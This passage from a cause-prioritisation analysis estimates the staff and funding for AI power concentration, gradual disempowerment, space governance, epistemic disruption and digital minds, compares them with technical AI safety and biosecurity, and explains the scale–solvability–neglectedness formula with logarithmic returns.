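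Courts depend on others to enforce their rulings. If the police and the civil service were AI systems loyal to the president, a judge could declare a seizure of power illegal and nothing would happen. If those systems reliably followed the law instead, the ruling could bind all of them at once, perhaps more firmly than it binds human officials today. Ordinary legal work would then be very valuable, but only because someone had done the core work on law-following AI. One hard problem in that core work, raised by Longview, is what a model should do when an order looks valid but the model expects a court to strike it down.

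Legislatures have the most influence before a government adopts AI. They can forbid any one official from commanding a whole network of autonomous weapons, or require agencies to keep the logs of their AI agents as official records. They would have less influence afterwards, particularly if the economy no longer depended on most voters' work. About half of world GDP, or $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If most of that went to the owners of AI systems instead, governments could raise their revenue from a few companies, and strikes would have little effect. Elections held every few years might also come too late to stop a group whose power grew every month.

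Antitrust law could stop one company from buying its rivals or controlling most of the computing power, as long as the company still needs the state's permission. But cases can take years, and a government racing another country may decide that national security matters more than market competition. Antitrust law also wouldn't stop a head of state from taking control of every AI company at once.

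**Anti-corruption bodies and the press** rely on insiders and documents. A plot carried out by AI agents would have fewer human witnesses, so whistleblower protection would help less. But AI agents can record everything they do, and auditors with access to complete logs might have better evidence than investigators get now. Whether auditors get that access is a political decision that has to be made before a plot begins.

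**Democracy organisations** vary the most in how well their work applies to AI-enabled power concentration. Election monitoring and voter registration help keep today's governments accountable, but they depend on election winners gaining control of the state. Work on limiting surveillance or distributing control of AI applies much better.

Safeguards that limit what a group can acquire are therefore more likely to hold than safeguards that rely on people refusing to help it afterwards. A count of work on this problem should give most routine work in courts, parliaments and election bodies a weight close to zero, even though a society would be in far more danger without those institutions. Groups that already work on government AI, surveillance or control of the AI industry should get a higher weight, perhaps 0.1 to 0.3.

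Some foundation money falls into this second category. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists funding for work on AI and the public interest, including $500,000 for civil liberties work at the Center for Democracy and Technology. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in grants linked to Humanity AI, including $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on national security and AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes around $10 million that Astralis and Macroscopic offered in 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China can influence AI.

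These three amounts total about $38 million. They would add $3.8 million to the total for power concentration at a weight of 0.1, or $11.4 million at 0.3. Both figures are probably too high, because the grants also cover subjects such as labour and climate, the grants may last several years, and the Ford and MacArthur amounts may overlap.

### Low, central and high figures

| Core work | Low | Central | High |
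|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration: people, late 2026 | 20 FTEs | 36 FTEs | 60 FTEs |
| Gradual disempowerment: people, late 2026 | 3 FTEs | 8 FTEs | 15 FTEs |
| Power concentration: money, 2025 | $0.7m | $3.5m | $6.3m |
| Power concentration: money, 2026 | $2.4m | $6.3m | $17m |
| Gradual disempowerment: money, 2026 | $0.4m | $1.4m | $2.6m |

Only the low figure for 2025 comes from identifiable grants. It is the sum of about $400,000 a year from the Future of Life Institute's programme and the $298,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the AI & Democracy Foundation and Forethought. The central figure for 2025 assumes 20 FTEs at $175,000 each, the average cost used in the digital minds estimate. The high figure assumes the field had already reached its 2026 size.

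The low and central figures for 2026 are the number of people multiplied by $120,000 and $175,000. The high figure for power concentration is instead the sum of possible grants: $3.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $1.7 million from GTR, and $12 million from Longview (one $1 million grant in each of its 12 priority areas). Longview's share is the most uncertain. If its grants averaged $100,000, the total would fall from $17 million to $6.2 million.

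## Money and people going to space governance and epistemic disruption

Diplomats have been negotiating rules for space since the 1950s, and researchers were studying rumours and propaganda long before language models existed, but very few of these people work on what AGI would change. Estimates for space governance and epistemic disruption therefore depend mostly on how much of each older field they include. Published figures for space range from about one FTE to 500 people. Deciding what to include matters even more for epistemic disruption, because ordinary AI products that help people find and check information could also count.

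### The published estimates for space governance

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* estimates that 400–500 people work directly on the subject, including academics, corporate strategists and the staff of national and international agencies. It also estimates that fewer than five people research space governance "from a longtermist perspective", meaning its effects on the very long-run future. Together, those few may do no more than one person's full-time work.

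Some longtermist research is not core work. A study of how a written constitution might guide a Mars settlement over several centuries would be longtermist, but it would have little bearing on a company that uses AI to outgrow every country on Earth within a few years. Strictly defined, core staff could have amounted to less than one FTE.

Fin Moorhouse wrote the profile in February 2022. That year he also brought together the first group of effective altruists interested in space, so he probably knew nearly everyone he was counting. 80,000 Hours updated parts of the profile in 2025, but the profile still recommends working at the Global Priorities Institute, which closed that year, so the staff estimate may not have been updated either.

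### Organisations working on the long-term future of space

The Center for Space Governance launched in July 2022 with several members of Moorhouse's group, and planned to focus its research on long-term questions. The Space Futures Initiative aimed to bring together students and academics to study the same subject. The Space Generation Advisory Council's *Future Space Generations* names these two as organisations founded to deal with long-term risks in space. The council is a network of students and young professionals, and its own project on long-term space policy is closer to core work than most work in the older field.

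Interest among effective altruists then seems to have fallen. *Space Governance is not a cause area* calls the subject "briefly trendy" and says that work on it has become rarer. One cause was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had funded the Space Futures Initiative among others. Many of the people involved appear to have moved to AI safety. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the career of Gustavs Zilgalvis, a founding director of the Center for Space Governance. The podcast episode *The Path to Mars Governance* introduces him as a master's student at Stanford and a fellow at the research organisation RAND, where he specialised in the geopolitics and economics of AI. Counting every director of a small centre as one FTE would clearly overstate the size of the field.

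Forethought now produces much of the work that connects space with AGI. Moorhouse co-wrote its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which recommends designing a legal framework for property claims in space before an intelligence explosion begins. But Forethought's researchers also work on coups, AI character and other subjects. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million for the whole organisation to expand until June 2027, or $2.4 million for its baseline budget alone. If a tenth of the larger amount went to space, that would be $390,000 for the entire period.

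Dedicated funding for space governance is hard to find. None of the thirteen funders that Manifund profiles lists it as an interest, although the Transformative AI Fund supports work on governance after AGI, which could include space governance.

A range of one to five FTEs still seems reasonable for late 2026. Forethought has added some work since 2022, while the moves to AI safety have reduced it. The range is a judgement that relies heavily on an old estimate, and if the true figure is one FTE, one more full-time researcher would double it.

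### What space lawyers cover and what they leave open

The older field works on problems that would exist without AI. About 12,000 satellites were operating in mid-2025, and no international authority both monitors traffic in orbit and enforces rules for it. The Secure World Foundation (2026) listed its call for research fellowship applications under subjects such as space traffic management, space law and the tracking of objects in orbit. Other specialists work on preventing attacks on satellites. A country that suddenly loses its early-warning satellites may think a nuclear attack has begun, so preventing such attacks could matter a great deal for peace, but it would not settle who gets the resources in space.

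This leaves resources outside the solar system uncovered, for example. MacAskill argues in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that nearly all the resources humanity could ever use are there, so whoever decides who owns them will largely determine the future. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" anywhere in outer space, whether by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". But the treaty doesn't define national appropriation, and it is unclear whether a company may keep what it takes.

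Governments and space lawyers have worked on this ambiguity for years, mainly for the Moon and asteroids. The United States passed a law in 2015 providing for private property rights in space, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have their own laws on space resources. More than 40 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led framework for exploration, while China and Russia have announced a rival lunar programme with separate rules. A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is also discussing the law on space resources, but slowly.

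All of these arrangements depend on a government that can license a company, fine it or take it to court, but a probe on its way to another star would soon be beyond any government's reach. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which small, extremely fast probes build settlements from stored blueprints and then build more probes. A single burst of launches could eventually settle much of the reachable universe, and this would be hard to reverse.

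Useful rules would therefore have to exist before the first launch and cover who may send probes, how to divide whatever the probes reach, and what sort of government or values the probes carry. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring uncrewed missions to respond to messages from Earth after launch. Radio waves would always overtake the craft, but they fade over long distances, so even this modest rule raises an engineering problem.

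MacAskill's *How to make the future better* considers agreements that take effect only under certain conditions, such as when an intelligence explosion has begun or when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Someone who has worked on asteroid mining could help draft such an agreement because they would know, for example, why the Moon Agreement of 1979 failed. It called space resources the "common heritage of mankind", which seemed to mean that anyone who extracted them would have to share all the rewards, and no major spacefaring country ratified it. But choosing the right trigger also requires a view of how fast AI could expand industry into space, which a space lawyer wouldn't necessarily have.

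### Narrow and broad figures for space governance

Specialists in resource ownership therefore deserve some weight and specialists in satellite traffic almost none. 80,000 Hours does not break down its figure of 400–500 people by subject. The table uses the midpoint of 450 for the partial weights and assumes, for illustration, that a tenth of them work on resource ownership.

| What counts | FTEs |
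|---|---|
| Core work only | 1–5 |
| Core work, plus resource specialists at a weight of 0.2 | 10–14 |
| Core work, plus the whole older field at a weight of 0.1 | 46–50 |
| Everyone in full | 400–500 |

The first row is the narrow estimate and the last row is the broad one. They differ because of one judgement about how much general expertise in space policy would help with a sudden, AI-driven race for resources. The second row is probably the fairest estimate, but it depends on the assumed tenth.

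Core work would cost $0.2 million to $0.9 million a year at $175,000 per person, the average used for digital minds and power concentration. Employing 400–500 people at the same average would cost $70 million to $88 million a year. Total spending on space is no guide to either figure, because very little of it pays for work on rules. Government space budgets came to about $70 billion a year, according to 80,000 Hours, which cites a 2019 source.

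### Research on misinformation and platforms

Work on epistemic disruption is more scattered. Its oldest part is research on how false claims spread, who believes them and what social media platforms can do about them, such as labelling posts or changing what their algorithms recommend. Psychologists, political scientists, communication researchers and computer scientists contribute to it.

Lists of AI safety funders are of little use for measuring spending on this research, because universities, research councils and general-purpose foundations pay for so much of it. The closest match in Manifund's digest is Macroscopic, which also gives to "reason & democracy", but the digest doesn't include an amount for that. To get a proper total, someone would have to sort the projects in university and research council records by hand.

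The estimate depends as much on the weight given to misinformation researchers as on their total number. For every thousand researchers, a weight of 0.01 adds ten FTEs and a weight of 0.1 adds a hundred. There are good reasons to choose a low weight. Although the field's methods for measuring whether people change their minds, and whether the change lasts, work just as well when an AI system does the persuading, its findings about platforms are less useful. A platform can put a warning on a public post because everyone sees the same post, but a chatbot can give each person a different argument in private. This leaves the platform nothing to label and makes it much harder for outsiders to notice a pattern.

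### Studies of AI persuasion

Core work on epistemic disruption includes studies of AI persuasion, such as the GPT-4 experiment on conspiracy theories, and Mila's project on AI manipulation of online discussions. The Future of Life Institute funded the Mila project through its power concentration programme, whose typical grants provide about $33,000 to $500,000 a year, depending on their total size and length.

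Counting the people is difficult. A psychologist may run one experiment with a language model and several others unrelated to AI. AI company staff who test the persuasiveness of their own models already belong to technical AI safety. Finnveden's 2023 guess of fewer than ten full-time years of work covers only effective altruists, so it cannot be used as a current headcount.

Persuasion experiments can show whether a conversation changes one person's mind, but they mostly leave open whether a group could stop millions of people from seeing what was happening and acting together, which it would need to do to take power. Hadshar calls this "epistemic interference". In *New 80k problem profile*, she reports that while writing the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration, she found "surprisingly little analysis" of how it could happen in practice, how much it would matter or how to stop it.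 She hoped she had missed existing work, but thought it more likely that there wasn't much. She also suspects that the point of no return could come early, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every later contest.

Hadshar's remark is fairly good evidence that the core literature is thin, because she was looking for this work to write about it, and nine people gave her comments or other help, including several who research power concentration. But most of them probably know the AI literature better than the political science of censorship and propaganda, where relevant studies may use different terms.

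By April 2026 Hadshar had written more on the subject in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power*. She points out that control of information has often played a large part in coups and in the erosion of democracies. If people understood their own interests, a would-be autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority, though a sufficiently powerful executive might go ahead without either. She describes the piece as a half-hour note, so it does little to fill the gap she had found.

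### AI tools for reasoning and coordination

AI could also improve public reasoning. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025) divides the tools that might help into two groups. Epistemic tools include fact-checkers, forecasting systems and, more speculatively, aids to moral reasoning. Coordination tools help people who disagree reach and keep agreements, for example by finding deals that human negotiators would miss, or by checking for forbidden weapons programs without exposing the parties' other activities.

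Qureshi wrote in September 2025 that only "a handful of projects" were building such tools. She thought it would be good for a few hundred people to work on them, which suggests that the number at the time was much lower. She gives no headcount. Several funders and fellowships have supported this work or something close to it:

| Source | Amount | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $8m–$10m, planned | AI for forecasting and sound reasoning |
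| Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three partners | Up to $10m | Safety of systems with many AI agents |
| Funders on Lightcone Commons | $275,000 | Manifold Markets, a prediction market |
| Cosmos Institute and FIRE | $1,000–$10,000 each | Small projects on AI and truth-seeking |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,000–$50,000 per fellow | A 12-week fellowship in 2025 |

The funding call from Coefficient Giving is the most important entry. Its forecasting team planned to award $8 million to $10 million, though the actual amount may have been different. It expected to make grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. The team was more confident about forecasting than about sound reasoning in general, so it expected to fund more forecasting projects. It also took seriously the risk that the grants would speed up AI capabilities, since work on forecasting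 and reasoning tools might produce useful training data.

The smaller programmes pay for very little full-time work. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* lasted from July to October 2025, so each fellow contributed less than a quarter of an FTE for the year. According to a comment on a Forethought newsletter, apparently by someone who helped run the fellowship, participants were continuing several projects afterwards, some with the foundation's support. The same comment said it was uncertain whether there would be another cohort.

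Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* introduces 24 people, whose grants total at most $240,000. The institute awards the truth-seeking grants with FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. It announced them alongside general grants for subjects such as human autonomy and alignment, so some of the money may be for work outside this section's topics.

The call for research on multi-agent safety is mainly about what could go wrong when many AI systems interact, though someone building an AI negotiator could use the results. The call closed in August 2026, and no winners had been announced by November. Technical AI safety totals already include Schmidt Sciences' share, so adding it here would count the money twice.

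Companies spend far more than any of these funders on products that help people reason. The research assistant Elicit grew out of Ought, a nonprofit lab that set out to scale up good reasoning. Qureshi credits Elicit's co-founder Jungwon Byun with helping millions of researchers. OpenAI and Google sell "deep research" tools that read large numbers of sources and write up the results. These products are at most adjacent to the work this section covers. Counting them in full would make epistemic tools one of the best-funded subjects in AI and hide how little money goes to tools with few paying customers. Traders will pay for better market forecasts, for instance, but there is much less demand for software that helps people think about ethics.

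### Narrow and broad figures for epistemic disruption

Without a headcount, the best guide to the size of the core field is the money in Coefficient Giving's call. The call would provide $7.2 million a year if it awarded $9 million and the average project lasted 15 months, which are the midpoints of its ranges. That would pay for about 41 people at $175,000 each, or fewer if the projects spent heavily on computing.

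But forecasting tools may not belong in the core, because banks and businesses would want them anyway. If a third of the money went to other kinds of sound reasoning, excluding forecasting would shrink the core to $2.4 million a year, enough for about 14 people. Forecasting may still belong because the grants can pay for predictions about AI policy or the risk of war, which companies have less reason to supply.

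| What counts | Money per year | People it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: a third of Coefficient Giving's call | $2.4m | 14 |
| Narrow: the whole call | $7.2m | 41 |
| Broad: the whole call, multi-agent safety and the smaller grants | About $14m | 80 |

If Coefficient Giving awarded what it planned, the narrow figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because they leave out academic studies of AI persuasion. The broad figure assumes that the multi-agent call pays out its full $10 million over an average of 18 months.

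Even the broad figure is a minimum for work related to epistemic disruption, because it excludes misinformation research and everything companies spend on their own products. Including just 1,000 misinformation researchers at a weight of 0.1 would raise the total from 80 people to 180. The weight given to that older research affects the estimate for this problem more than any grant in the table.

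## Comparing the totals

The estimates for the two sides come from different years and use different definitions, so it helps to explain what each one covers before calculating ratios. The table gives central estimates, with low and high estimates in brackets. For space governance and epistemic disruption, it gives only a range.

| Problem | Core people | Core money, 2026 | Adjacent work | Date or basis | Confidence |
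|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, including alignment | 1,000 (564–3,000) | $1bn ($450m–$1.85bn) | 84,000–103,000 academic AI researchers in 2020 | 2025 to late 2026 | Medium |
| Digital minds | 45 (30–70) | $5.4m ($2m–$15m) | Consciousness science and philosophy of mind, size unknown | Late 2026 | Medium for people, low for money |
| Power concentration | 36 (20–60) | $6.3m ($2.4m–$17m) | Courts, legislatures and watchdogs, with 30,000 people in the US federal courts alone | Late 2026 | Medium for people, low for money |
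| Gradual disempowerment | 8 (3–15) | $1.4m ($0.4m–$2.6m) | No separate count | Late 2026 | Low |
| Space governance | 1–5 | $0.2m–$0.9m | 400–500 people in space policy | Late 2026, from a 2022 estimate | Low |
| Epistemic disruption | 14–41 | $2.4m–$7.2m | Misinformation research, size unknown | One funder's planned grants | Low |

The amount for technical AI safety is what philanthropists committed during the year, while the other amounts are closer to what each field spends in a year. All the amounts exclude funding from governments and AI companies. The confidence ratings are judgements about how much a careful recount could change the figures.

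### The ratio of people

People usually describe digital minds and power concentration as each having "a few dozen" workers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at 604 FTEs. If that figure is right and "a few dozen" means 24 to 60 people, technical safety has about 10 to 25 times as many people as either problem.

Removing the duplicate entry for Apart Research barely changes this range. If the 2025 count missed a third to a half of the field, as one reader suggested, the range becomes 15 to 50. But people who estimate the size of the smaller fields probably miss some colleagues too, so correcting only the technical count would overstate the gap.

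The central estimates for late 2026 are similar, with ratios of 22 for digital minds and 28 for power concentration. How a few borderline cases are classified can change these ratios noticeably. Longview's *New RFP on extreme power concentration* includes secret loyalties and law-following AI among its priority areas, and both need technical researchers. About seven of the 36 people working on power concentration are at Formation Research, Apollo, Redwood or the AI companies. Counting those seven as technical safety staff would raise the ratio from 28 to 35.

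Replacing 604 with the "few thousand" people that 80,000 Hours thinks work on major AI risks changes the ratio much more. With 3,000 people, it becomes between 50 and 125 to one, but the two counts cover different categories. The few thousand may include people who work on power concentration, so some people could be counted on both sides. The few dozen are only the people who focus on that one problem. A fair comparison would divide the 3,000 by everyone whose work is relevant to power concentration, including many lawyers and surveillance researchers, but nobody has counted them.

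80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* contains a milder version of this mismatch. It estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control and only "tens" focus on power concentration. But its source for the 1,000 is the 2025 count of the whole AI safety field, and about 500 of those people do non-technical work. The guide also says only "a handful" of people work on digital minds. If a handful means five, the ratio of alignment and control researchers to people working on digital minds would be 200 to 1. But the "handful" figure comes from a discussion of how to find a middle way between treating AI systems as tools and giving them rights, which is only part of the digital minds field.

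Comparing technical safety with one small problem at a time also makes the gap look larger. The five problems in the table have 104 to 135 core workers in total, using central estimates where they exist. Technical safety has 7 to 10 times as many.

### Adding adjacent work to both sides

The next table applies the same weight to adjacent work on both sides. For technical safety, it counts 1,000 researchers as core and the other 2,000 people in 80,000 Hours' "few thousand" as adjacent. This gives a total of 1,020 at a weight of 0.01 and 1,200 at a weight of 0.1.

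| Problem | Core people | Adjacent people | Ratio, core only | Ratio at 0.01 | Ratio at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space governance | 3 | 450 in space policy | 333 | 136 | 25 |
| Power concentration | 36 | 30,000 in US federal courts | 28 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Epistemic disruption | 41 | 1,000 misinformation researchers, for illustration | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Digital minds | 45 | 166 consciousness researchers, a minimum | 22 | 22 | 19 |

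The ratio for digital minds hardly changes, but only because the count used, 166, is the number of people who answered one conference survey. If the count were 5,000 consciousness scientists and philosophers, the ratio would fall to about 2 at a weight of 0.1.

Power concentration is the case most sensitive to the choice of weight. At a weight of about 0.04, the staff of the US federal courts alone would close the gap, while at 0.001 the ratio would still be 15. Most routine court work deserves a weight near zero, but someone who expects courts to keep working well after governments adopt AI could reasonably conclude that power concentration isn't neglected.

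The choice of adjacent workers matters just as much for technical safety. Replacing the 2,000 people with the 84,000 academic AI researchers, weighted at 0.1, raises its total to 9,400. The ratios then become 196 for space governance, 153 for digital minds, 67 for epistemic disruption and 3 for power concentration. The ratio for power concentration would fall below 1 if that field's count also included enough staff from legislatures, regulators and other countries' courts.

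### The ratio of money

The gap in money is several times larger than the gap in people:

| Problem | People | Money, using 2026 commitments to technical safety | Money, using estimated 2026 spending on technical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | 22 | 185 | 93–130 |
| Power concentration | 28 | 159 | 79–111 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 125 | 714 | 357–500 |
| Space governance | 200–1,000 | 1,100–5,000 | 560–3,500 |
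| Epistemic disruption | 24–71 | 139–417 | 69–292 |
| All five together | 7–10 | 47–64 | 24–45 |

The last column uses the earlier estimate that technical safety groups will spend $500 million to $700 million of philanthropic money in 2026. It is the fairer comparison because the figures for the smaller problems are also closer to yearly spending.

That spending comes to $500,000 to $700,000 per technical safety researcher, compared with $120,000 to $175,000 per person for digital minds and power concentration. Some of the difference is real, because alignment groups buy a lot of computing power and compete with AI companies for staff. But most of the central funding estimates for the smaller problems come from multiplying headcount by an assumed cost of $175,000 per person. If the true cost were $350,000, the funding ratios based on those estimates would halve. The headcount ratio is therefore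 better evidence of the gap.

Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 is not directly comparable with the $4 million programme on power concentration, so the ratio between them, about 88, is misleading. The first figure covers one funder's whole portfolio for a year, while the second covers a single public programme with projects lasting up to three years. Much of the $4 million also went to adjacent work, and the figure leaves out private money.

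The gap is much smaller when comparing individual programmes. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to AI safety research in 2025, 2.5 times the $4 million.

The central estimates for 2025 give a ratio of 100, so 88 happens to be close, but only because the errors roughly cancel. The low and high estimates for that year allow anything from 25 to about 800. Four checks catch most errors of this kind:

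- Use the same year. Dividing the $1 billion for technical safety in 2026 by the $3.5 million for power concentration in 2025 gives 286. Using the 2026 figure for both gives 159.
- Use the same scope. The high estimate of $1.85 billion includes the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million, and one of the three people Manifund could identify on that programme's team leads its work on biological threats. It is too broad to compare with core work on one problem.
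- Compare commitments with commitments, or spending with spending. Switching technical safety from commitments to spending lowers the ratio for power concentration from 159 to between 79 and 111.
- Include private money on both sides. AI companies may spend $300 million a year on safety staff, which would add about half to the estimated spending on technical safety. An unpublished $10 million for digital minds would be a much smaller omission in dollars, but it would nearly triple that field's total.

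### Biosecurity as a test case

Biosecurity is work to prevent or contain dangerous outbreaks, including those of engineered diseases. It is partly a non-alignment problem, because an AI that did exactly what its user asked could help the user make a biological weapon. Coefficient Giving warns in its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals that AI could make such weapons easier to develop.

Biosecurity is much better funded than the five problems in the table. Coefficient Giving gave it $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. The 2025 figure is about 20 times the central estimate of all philanthropic funding that year for either digital minds or power concentration.

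Coefficient Giving committed 5.6 times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. For 2026, its $1 billion for AI safety is a forecast for the full year, while its $150 million for biosecurity covers only about nine months. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would reach $200 million for the year, and the ratio would be about 5.

Some non-alignment problems are therefore more neglected than others. MacAskill allows for this by treating biological risk as an established area alongside technical alignment. He does not argue that everything except alignment is neglected.

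It isn't even clear that biosecurity gets less money than alignment. 80,000 Hours gives four figures:

| What counts as biosecurity | Amount |
|---|---|
| All spending on preventing and limiting outbreaks, 2024 | About $130bn |
| All spending, weighted by its relevance to catastrophic risks | $1bn–$10bn |
| Philanthropic spending | $1bn |
| The most effective work against worst-case pandemics | Probably under $100m |

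The first total is so large because governments pay for things like vaccines against known diseases and defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. These would do little against a new engineered virus. The second figure comes from the biosecurity expert Greg Lewis, who applied the same kind of discount that the weights apply to adjacent work.

In one of its charts, 80,000 Hours lists $10 billion for pandemics and $1 billion for AI alignment and control, so biosecurity appears to get ten times as much money. In Coefficient Giving's grants, however, AI safety gets about five times as much as biosecurity, so the two ratios differ by a factor of about fifty. The "under $100 million" figure may also be out of date, because Coefficient Giving's grants in the first nine months of 2026 already exceed it, although some of those grants may not fund the most effective work.

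### Growth

The gap in money between technical safety and the smaller problems seems to be widening:

| Money | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, Coefficient Giving only | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn, full-year forecast |
| Biosecurity, Coefficient Giving only | $30m | $65m | Over $150m by September |
| Digital minds, all philanthropy | No estimate | $3m | $5.4m |
| Power concentration, all philanthropy | No estimate | $3.5m | $6.3m |

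Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety and biosecurity each more than doubled in 2025. Its total giving rose by a little over 50 percent, so each area's share of the total grew.

The central estimates for digital minds and power concentration both rose by 80 percent in 2026. Funding for technical safety grew faster, even after allowing for multi-year grants. If grantees spent each year's commitments evenly over two years, Coefficient Giving's grants would have funded about $260 million of spending in 2025 and $676 million in 2026, an increase of 160 percent.

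The growth rates for the smaller problems are much less reliable than the totals because the 2025 figures rest on rough assumptions. If digital minds received only the $1.3 million in 2025 that public data can account for, its funding quadrupled, and the gap with technical safety narrowed.

Technical safety staff grew by an estimated 21 to 26 percent a year, and digital minds staff by 13 to 34 percent, so the smaller field may be growing faster. But even if digital minds grew by 34 percent a year and technical safety by only 21 percent, digital minds would need about 30 years to catch up. At 21 percent growth, technical safety added about 127 people in a year, more than the 81 who now work on digital minds and power concentration combined.

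Technical safety may still be falling behind AI capabilities. One commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the workforce developing more capable AI grows by 30 to 40 percent a year, partly because OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

### Rankings that hold under different definitions

For core work, technical safety has more people and money than digital minds, power concentration, gradual disempowerment, space governance and epistemic disruption combined. The highest estimates for those five areas add up to 230 people, including the broad figure of 80 for epistemic disruption, while the lowest estimate for technical safety is 564. In 2026, the five areas get at most about $50 million in total, and technical safety gets at least $450 million. Alignment alone would have more people than the five areas combined if more than about 40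 percent of the 564 worked on it.

Biosecurity also gets more philanthropic money than any of the five, even if only a fifth of Coefficient Giving's $150 million goes to core work on AGI-era risks.

Space governance has fewer core workers than digital minds, power concentration or epistemic disruption, but its range overlaps with that of gradual disempowerment. It would no longer rank near the bottom if everyone in space policy counted in full, because those 400 to 500 people far outnumber the core staff of any of the other four areas.

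The ranges for digital minds, power concentration and epistemic disruption overlap too much to rank the three areas. Power concentration has slightly more money than digital minds in the central estimates for 2026, but one large grant from Macroscopic could reverse that order.

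## Turning a resource gap into marginal value

About 22 times as many people work on technical AI safety as on digital minds, but one more person wouldn't necessarily do 22 times as much good in the smaller field. The difference also depends on how much solving each problem is worth, how far extra work goes towards solving it, and how fast the value of each new recruit falls as a field grows. Effective altruists combine these factors in a formula, and the result depends heavily on how fast they assume that value falls.

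### The three-factor formula

The aim is to estimate the good done by one extra unit of resources, such as a dollar or a year of someone's work. 80,000 Hours writes this as the product of three fractions:

good done / extra unit = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit)

The fractions stand for scale, solvability and neglectedness. Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 points, so each percent solved is worth 10, and that 1 percent more work would solve 0.1 percent of the problem. If 40 people already work on it, one more is an increase of 2.5 percent. The extra person therefore does 10 × 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.5 points of good.

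"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear on the bottom of one fraction and the top of the next, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra unit of resources. The last fraction is 1/R, where R is the amount of resources the problem already has, because adding one unit to R units is a proportional increase of 1/R.

80,000 Hours credits Coefficient Giving with the original, informal version. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt reached a very similar formula in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) by comparing spending a dollar on research now with spending it a year later. The benefit of spending it now is tB/z, where B is the value of having a solution a year sooner, z is everything spent on the problem so far, and t measures tractability. He hadn't set out to reproduce the three factors, and took the match as some evidence that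 they were sound.

Cotton-Barratt tried a later version of the formula on nuclear fusion, with rough inputs. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its present level. Tractability is 0.5 divided by 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), or about 0.11. Multiplying this by the benefit and dividing by annual spending gives about $22 of benefit per extra dollar. If the same chance of success required 10,000 times the present total spending, the benefit per extra dollar would only halve, to about $11. This is why Cotton-Barratt thinks tractability may matter less than the other two factors, provided a solution is possible.

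80,000 Hours divides by the resources a problem has now, while z covers all past spending. The two measures give the same ratio between fields that have grown at the same steady rate, but a young, fast-growing field has less past work relative to its current size. If a field of 600 people had grown by 21 percent a year and a field of 40 by 34 percent, the larger one would have 15 times as many people but about 22 times as much accumulated work.

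The value of extra work now also depends on future resources. In Cotton-Barratt's model, extra work now brings the solution forward. If 1,000 people are working on the problem when they solve it, one extra person-year today saves a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. If AI systems are by then doing the work of a million researchers, that person-year saves about 30 seconds.

### Logarithmic returns

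The formula is true by definition, so showing that small fields are better also requires an assumption about how progress depends on resources. The usual assumption is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. The total good done is then s × ln R, where R is resources and s is scale multiplied by solvability. The value of one more unit of resources is the slope of that curve, s/R. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the same derivation. If two fields have the same s, growing one from 40 people to 80 does as much good as growing the other from 600 to 1,200, but takes 40 recruits instead of 600.

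In another essay from the same series, Cotton-Barratt explains why research might behave like this. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take about a year of work, ten that take ten years and ten that take 100. Suppose also that the hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. The three groups then take about 10, 100 and 1,000 years of work, so each does the same amount of good as the one before for ten times the effort. The pattern is similar whether researchers start with the best projects or the easiest, or work on everything at once.

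*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the 80,000 Hours framework, points out that most of the value of inventing a vaccine comes at the end, so early hours of work are worth no more than late ones. That would be a good reason to ignore diminishing returns on such all-or-nothing problems if people knew how many hours the job would take. Cotton-Barratt treats the amount of work needed as unknown. If it is as likely to be between 100 and 200 years as between 1,000 and 2,000, each doubling of the work done has the same chance of solving the problem, and expected returns are logarithmic. This argument fails when people know that a problem needs far more work than a doubling would provide, as with COVID-19, where going from $1 million to $2 million would not have produced and distributed a vaccine.

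Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning and end of a field, and digital minds and power concentration are both near the beginning. At zero resources, s/R is infinite, which cannot be right. 80,000 Hours avoids very high scores by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Space governance may get as little as $0.2 million a year, so this assumption would make it look up to five times less neglected.

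Uncertainty about R has the opposite effect, because the formula uses the average of 1/R. If space governance is equally likely to have one full-time person or five, that average is 0.6, the same as for a field of about 1.7 people, even though the average size is three.

### An example with 600 people and 40

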